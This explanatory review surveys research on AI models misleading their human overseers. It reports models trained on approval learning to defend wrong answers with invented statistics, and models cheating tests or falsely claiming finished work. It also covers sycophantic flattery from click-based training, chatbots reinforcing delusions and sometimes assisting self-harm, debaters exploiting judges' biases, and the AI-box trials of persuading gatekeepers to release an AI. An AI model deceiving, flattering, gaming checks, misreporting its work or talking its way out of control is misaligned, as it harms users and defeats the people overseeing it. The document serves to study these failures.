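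The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
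|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. It made their arguments for wrong answers more consistent, and the models supported these arguments with invented statistics that readers found convincing. It also made their programs harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed every test that its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the version written before training passed 58% of the full set.

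The judges had not become careless; the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct, and those models misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened the study considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the team's code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482 during training. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no basis for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The code also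 cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model now became more accurate as it earned higher rewards. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests on people. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real judges cannot read everything either, but the original paper does not mention this.

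The results still show that people can get worse at catching a model's errors after it is trained on a stand-in for their approval, but they are poor evidence that ordinary, competent training has this effect. The conditions were unusual for a reading test, because the model couldn't find the correct answers and the reward model couldn't detect them. These conditions may be more common when people use AI on unsolved problems.

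### Twenty minutes of research

People can also misjudge a system that was not trained against them. Most users know that chatbots are usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how this knowledge affects people who are trying to catch a chatbot's errors. In two experiments, people without specialist knowledge answered two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

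In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after discussing them with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Another group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own accuracy.

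The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They first said how confident they were in each answer, then saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model. The researchers told them that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without any other AI system, and gave their final confidence. Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

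Participants without the research questions were right 74% of the time, and those with them 73%. The difference was not significant overall, and in the first of the two waves of participants the questions seemed to do harm. Altogether, the participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research and were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. One participant who answered incorrectly felt almost able to put their confidence at 100% after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

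People who look for a mistake and find none can reasonably become a little more confident. How much more depends on how likely the search was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. If the search would expose nine in ten wrong answers, finding nothing should raise that chance to 97%. If it would expose only two in ten, the chance should rise to 79%. Someone checking a surgical answer who has never studied surgery is probably closer to the second case, but may feel closer to the first after 20 minutes of careful reading.

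At least some of these errors happened because people didn't find the right information. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert said that at least one of the six accompanying research questions would probably have led a beginner toward the right answer. But on average only 39% of the research questions would have, and participants had no way to tell which. The research still helped somewhat, because people's confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

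Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia's team reanalyzed the factual questions, they found that people who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns in the conversation than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and that people did best when they asked the model nothing.

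This pattern suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise copying the model. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers to a four-choice test and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone will score 55% and the model 70%, but together they will score 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), even though the person corrects the model only on questions they already know the answer to. On questions where the person knows nothing, the pair will do exactly as well as the model, and the person will provide no oversight.

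The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The 2022 study also found gains on questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full. The number of turns was unrelated to success on those questions, so copying the model is a less likely explanation for the gains.

The two experiments tested simple methods, with untrained judges and models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues say that little can be learned from their results about more elaborate methods, but they recommend that any future method should have to beat always trusting the model. This test gets harder as models improve, because a judge who always trusts a model that is right 99% of the time will be right just as often.

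### Explanations that keep people's trust

Many AI systems explain their answers, partly so that people can decide when to trust them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether explanations help people decide. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI system's answer and explanation. In 30 cases the answer was wrong and the explanation was written to make it convincing. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

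About two-thirds of the time, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When people relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 compared with 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more.

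The team had also filtered these explanations by having a language model rate them and dropping those that seemed least trustworthy. People weren't rewarded for being right and, unlike Recchia's participants, weren't told to research the answers. Even so, the explanation helped least on the hard questions, where people needed it most.

People may also fail to notice that someone has tampered with an explanation. In Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the AI system's recommendation stayed the same and only the explanation changed. People generally noticed nothing wrong with the altered explanations, which influenced their decisions.

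### Debate

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. Each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a false claim should be harder to defend than a true one. Debate should help people find possible mistakes more than it helps them check whether those mistakes are real, because the judge still has to decide which copy to believe.

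The evidence from people is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. In the basic test, judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

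So debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges still finished only about eight points above chance. Earlier studies also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting judges answer alone.

Debaters can also win by rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known human bias by making the arguments longer, adding needless jargon, using logical fallacies or emphasizing first impressions. Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a bonus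 for naming the real culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose case was rewritten (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any one of the four techniques. Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used them. Of those judges, 48% had sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. Speaking order made a bigger difference than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

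This result is also selected, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric that had already passed this test, which is appropriate for studying an opponent that would also test its arguments first. But nobody trained these debaters to win, so the study doesn't show that debaters would discover such tactics for themselves.

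The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of its research agendas, *Cognitive Science*, describes earlier trials in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making arguments so tangled that nobody could find the flaw. Theorists have designed a new form of debate to deal with tangled arguments, but according to the agenda, nobody has tested it on people.

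Most training debates would probably have AI judges, because people are too slow. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges and made some of them less accurate. They also describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate makes models less likely to earn rewards by exploiting their judges, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games. Debate did better than the other methods at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method worked less often as that system grew stronger.

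### How much human error can debate survive?

The mathematical theory of debate treats the judge as a "human oracle" that answers any question, though perhaps not the same way every time. The debaters break a big question into many small ones, and the oracle answers those that matter. Random errors do little harm, because several people can answer the same question and the most common answer will usually be right. Systematic errors are more serious, because asking again produces the same mistake.

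One way to handle them is to assume that people are wrong about no more than a small fraction of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which:

Pr(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn at random from μ

Here ε (epsilon) is the error fraction, and μ (mu) is the distribution of questions used to measure it. An ε of 0.01 allows errors on 1% of those questions.

The rules of debate can then allow for those errors. Alice, one copy of the system, argues that a claim is true, and Bob, another copy, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes on up to a fraction ε of the questions. This lets him remove human mistakes that Alice has built her case on, but he can also replace correct answers, so Alice will lose some cases in which she is right. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument for her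 claim that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

Suppose a debate comes down to 200 questions and Bob may overrule two of the answers. Bob can defeat a 200-step proof, because one wrong step breaks it. But suppose Alice has five separate tests of whether a bridge is safe, each resting on its own 40 questions, and any three are enough. Bob can spoil two of the tests, and the other three still support her claim. This rule favours claims with several independent lines of support over claims that depend on a single chain of reasoning.

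The example assumes that Bob's 1% applies to the questions in that one debate. If it applies instead to everything people might be asked, say a million questions, Bob could overrule 10,000 answers, including all 200 about the bridge, and Alice could prove almost nothing. Measuring ε over the questions that trained debaters ask would avoid this problem. But debaters may steer toward strange questions that people find unusually hard, and it is much less plausible that people get 99% of those right.

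A more basic objection is that measuring ε requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can count people's mistakes about detective stories because the author has named the culprit, but no answer key exists for whether a new AI system is safe.

Two partial solutions are possible. Researchers could give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with far more time, and count how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. This would catch errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not errors the experts share. Researchers could also raise ε until debates no longer settle anything useful, then lower it slightly. This would give as much protection as possible while keeping debates useful, but that may not be enough.

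The same difficulty affects the simpler case of a person questioning one AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for such conversations. But the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and each user has to supply both numbers.

### Errors unlike human ones

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, including research on how to make later systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at AISI, argue that this could produce convincing but badly misleading evidence of safety, even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

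Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether an experiment's code runs is easy to check. Deciding whether good behaviour in a hundred laboratory tests means that a system will behave well in the world is not. Human researchers make mistakes on such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI researchers to be harder to catch, for several reasons:

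- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a system might name a file in a way that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for deception.
- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all.
- Copies of one system share the same training, so they are likely to share the same mistakes.
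- The amount of research may be too great for people to review carefully.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people combine many results. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If a false assumption would make every study wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A reader who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study was done honestly and carefully and its stated uncertainty was correct.

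Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because people might not discover that they wrongly judged a system safe until it has done serious harm.

This argument is about the future, and the evidence for it is limited so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. They concede that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. People can sometimes spot unfamiliar kinds of mistakes too. KataGo's failure to protect its rings of stones was quite unlike a human error, yet an expert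 understood it well enough to exploit it. The argument is strongest where approval has already filtered out the obvious errors.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in a companion paper from AISI, *AI alignment is a human problem*, that the difficulty lies largely in the people who supervise AI. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise for checking answers. They think the cognitive and social sciences could do much to ease these bottlenecks, and that researchers have neglected the question.

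### Making judges better

One hopeful approach is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. The councillors with a 40-page report on a bypass could check separately whether its traffic figures match last year's count, whether its costs resemble those of similar roads, and whether its conclusion follows from both. Some of these smaller questions still need judgement, such as whether last year was typical. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true of safety research. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when one mistaken assumption affects several of them.

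Another approach, rater assistance, gives judges an AI helper. GPT-4's research questions were a simple form of it, and they didn't help. But when Li and Yin adjusted explanations to improve people's decisions rather than distort them, people and the AI system together did significantly better on most of the tasks. In its agenda, AISI asks when people ignore such help, when they follow it uncritically, which questions they should put to a stronger system, and whether more time to think improves ratings.

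Groups of judges may do better than individuals. Carro and colleagues got their best human result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, by weighting the votes of several judges. AISI's agenda proposes giving more weight to confident ratings, or to people whose confidence has proved reliable. But confidence may be a poor guide, since Recchia's participants became more confident even when the model was wrong.

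Majority voting can correct some kinds of error and amplify others. If 11 judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if a question exploits a blind spot they share, so that each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong 92% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would make a wrong verdict even more likely. Judges with different training and habits are more useful, because a single trick is less likely to work on most of them.

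Researchers could also learn from the judges who succeed. In the detective debates, people whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Perhaps better judges naturally look at physical evidence, or perhaps telling people to do so would make them better. An experiment could test this by giving half the judges that instruction.

Researchers need questions that are hard for the judge but have known answers to test any of these methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can solve and beginners can't, or research finished too recently for the AI system to have learned the result. Both would show whether a method helps people catch mistakes that someone else can recognise. But if every expert shared a blind spot, the answer key would contain the same error, and a judge who avoided it would be marked wrong.

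## Case reports and data from chatbots in use

Ordinary users also judge AI systems, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on those clicks. The company withdrew it within days because the model flattered people too much.

This is about the closest real example so far of the LessWrong commenter's "otherwise sub-human" AI. GPT-4o was worse than people at many things, and nobody had told it to manipulate anyone.

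### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users or praising them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

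OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model complimented people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The model had done well on the company's automated tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard, since it relied largely on users' approval, which the new signal also rewarded. A model that won approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

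*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the model's sycophancy, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, long before finding out whether the advice was good.

### How clicks select for flattery

Training can produce flattery even if nobody wants it and the model has no plan to manipulate people. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to put their savings into a café. The chatbot could point out that the rent is too high, or it could call the idea inspired. The table gives invented scores for both replies.

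| Reply | Score on the main reward signal | Share of users who click thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the clicks have weight w, the total reward is

(1 − w) × main score + w × share of thumbs-up

The frank reply earns 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.1w, so training favours flattery once w is above one third. Near that point, a small change in the weights can reverse which reply training favours, even though users' tastes stay the same. Over many rounds of training, the model may come to agree with users more than any friend would, making its agreement a supernormal stimulus.

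Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable. No person chose the replies for their effect on anyone's vanity, but the training process, which was designed to favor replies that won approval, kept them for that reason.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish separate results for each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

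### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophancy was common well beyond one faulty update. The 11 language models they tested, from several companies, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

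In two other tests, on general requests for advice and on descriptions of harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. Most replies did neither, so the endorsement rates for those tests are based on a minority of answers. A typical model took a clear position on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

The team then ran three experiments on 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. Afterwards, the people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, on a scale from 1 to 7, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

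In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on how right they felt were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to reward the version that made people less willing to admit a mistake.

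Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is the best evidence in the study for a blind spot, because these people thought they were getting an outside opinion when they were mostly hearing their own. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that an AI system had written a reply and others that a person had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

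The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from people yielding to criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, in which a chatbot's flattery had no detectable link to how far people's opinions of feminism moved. Being pleasant to someone during a discussion is different from telling them they were right in a quarrel. Agreement may make people surer of what they already wanted to believe, even if it does little to change their minds.

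### Conversations that ended in delusion

During long conversations with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that it is conscious or that they have made a great scientific discovery. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat records of 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of the users died by suicide. The records contained 391,562 messages, so the team used a language model to label them. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers in about 78% of a sample.

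More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In 21.2%, they presented themselves as having feelings or consciousness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious.

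Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached to the chatbot would be more likely both to declare love and to keep talking. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Safeguards often failed when users were in crisis. The team found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

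The team recruited people who reported harm, many through a support group, and excluded records that showed no sign of delusion. It had no records from ordinary users for comparison. If chatbots flatter everyone in 70% of their messages, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people lost touch with reality when most users do not.

Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation excerpts from 18 users who had been through such episodes, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals.

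### Individual patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report by doctors, describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis and a good understanding of how language models work. Short of sleep after working on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. But it then described "digital resurrection tools", and as her conviction grew it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

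A psychiatric hospital admitted her a few hours later, and her delusions cleared within a week on medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and begun sleeping badly again. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The relapse suggests she could become ill without a flattering chatbot. Pierre and colleagues still think the chatbot helped form her first delusions, because it did far more than a television does when a patient believes the newsreader is sending messages.

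*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took a large amount of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept a total of about five hours over six nights while talking to GPT-4o about his spiritual awakening. GPT-4o gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. It also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

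Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken were the more likely cause of his illness. But the refusal is a clearer sign of the chatbot's influence than the delusions are, because he gave its advice as a reason for refusing. After he recovered, he wrote that at the time "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". This is the kind of failure a person cannot notice from the inside, though the drugs and lack of sleep could have caused it too.

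Illness can also lead people to chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot after he had been diagnosed with psychosis and started treatment. By contrast, *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had been exchanging messages with a chatbot for three months before her parents took her to hospital. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the timing does not establish the cause in her case either.

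Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish team's search for such cases across a whole psychiatric service, using the records of nearly 54,000 patients. The notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and the team judged that 38 of these patients might have come to harm, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for company or to learn about their illness. The rate of harm cannot be estimated from these numbers because doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

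### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a crisis. The table combines the percentages in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the total of 800 million weekly users from Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
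|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers should not be added. OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake. With signs this rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 350 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 300 of them. If it wrongly flags only 0.04% of everyone else, that adds 400 people. The system would flag 700 users in a million, or 0.07%, more than half of them by mistake.

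The company said that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared that model with GPT-4o on difficult cases found a smaller reduction, of 39% to 52%. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

Researchers were still relying on OpenAI's 2025 estimates a year later. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, for example, cites the estimate that more than a million users were in severe distress. It also reports surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people said they used chatbots for their mental health.

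### What is missing

None of these figures shows how many people chatbots have made ill. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, or about 3,000 a week. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, and some of their conversations would look alarming if published. To detect harm, researchers need to know how many similar people become ill without using chatbots.

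They also need to know whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first. A sleepless, agitated person may talk to a chatbot all night because nobody else is awake, and the conversation may then make the sleeplessness worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. That is plausible, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the published cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

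AI companies are well placed to find out, because they already test new versions of a model on some users and not others. Suppose a company gives a less sycophantic version to a million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the usual one. If 700 people in the first group showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week and 840 in the second, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The company would still have to check that it detected these signs equally well in both groups, since a flattering chatbot might encourage people to reveal more of them.

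### Known weaknesses at a new scale

The evidence is much stronger for flattery than for psychosis. Ordinary training on users' approval produced a model that flattered people, and many who tried it liked it. Experiments show that this kind of agreement makes people surer that they are right. The model therefore exploited a human weakness without having superhuman general abilities, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

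But people have long known about flattery. Even the more extreme cases have a precedent in *folie à deux*, in which one person passes a delusion to another, and Shah and Morrin note that others have already compared chatbots to it. Both adults in the detailed case reports could see that something had gone wrong once they had recovered, and doctors who read the conversations could explain what the chatbot had contributed. In the terms used here, these were failures to find, since people could recognise the problem afterwards.

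Studies like these would probably miss an unfamiliar weakness, though. Moore and colleagues built their list of labels from themes they noticed in the conversations and from standard psychiatric questionnaires, so an effect that nobody recognised would have no label. Similarly, if an odd turn of phrase made people click thumbs-up for no reason that anyone could state, training would reward it as readily as it rewards praise, and a test for sycophancy would not detect it.

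### The AI-box trials

Yudkowsky argued that a dangerous AI in a sealed computer would talk someone into releasing it, even if it could only exchange text with its makers. Some people thought this arrangement would be safe, so he tested it by playing the part of the AI himself. In March and July 2002 he held private text conversations with Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, who each took the role of gatekeeper. Both let the AI out, although Yudkowsky had offered to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept it in.

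After the second trial, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules:

- The players set a minimum length for the conversation beforehand. Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking.
- The person playing the AI may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
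- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Another player has reported three wins and three losses.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games would be compatible with a true release rate from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were not, because at first he played only against people who favoured sealing AI in and could not imagine being persuaded. That makes the two early releases more surprising, but a release put nobody in danger and lost the gatekeepers very little money.

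Because of the secrecy rule, people cannot say that the same argument would not have worked on them. They also cannot judge whether a person guarding a real AI would have given in, or whether the gatekeepers had a weakness that psychologists already knew about. The two losses are also inconclusive, since a gatekeeper who can resist a human player might not resist something more persuasive.

The rules also gave one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI and did not allow them to consult friends. A real laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee, but said he did not have time to run it.
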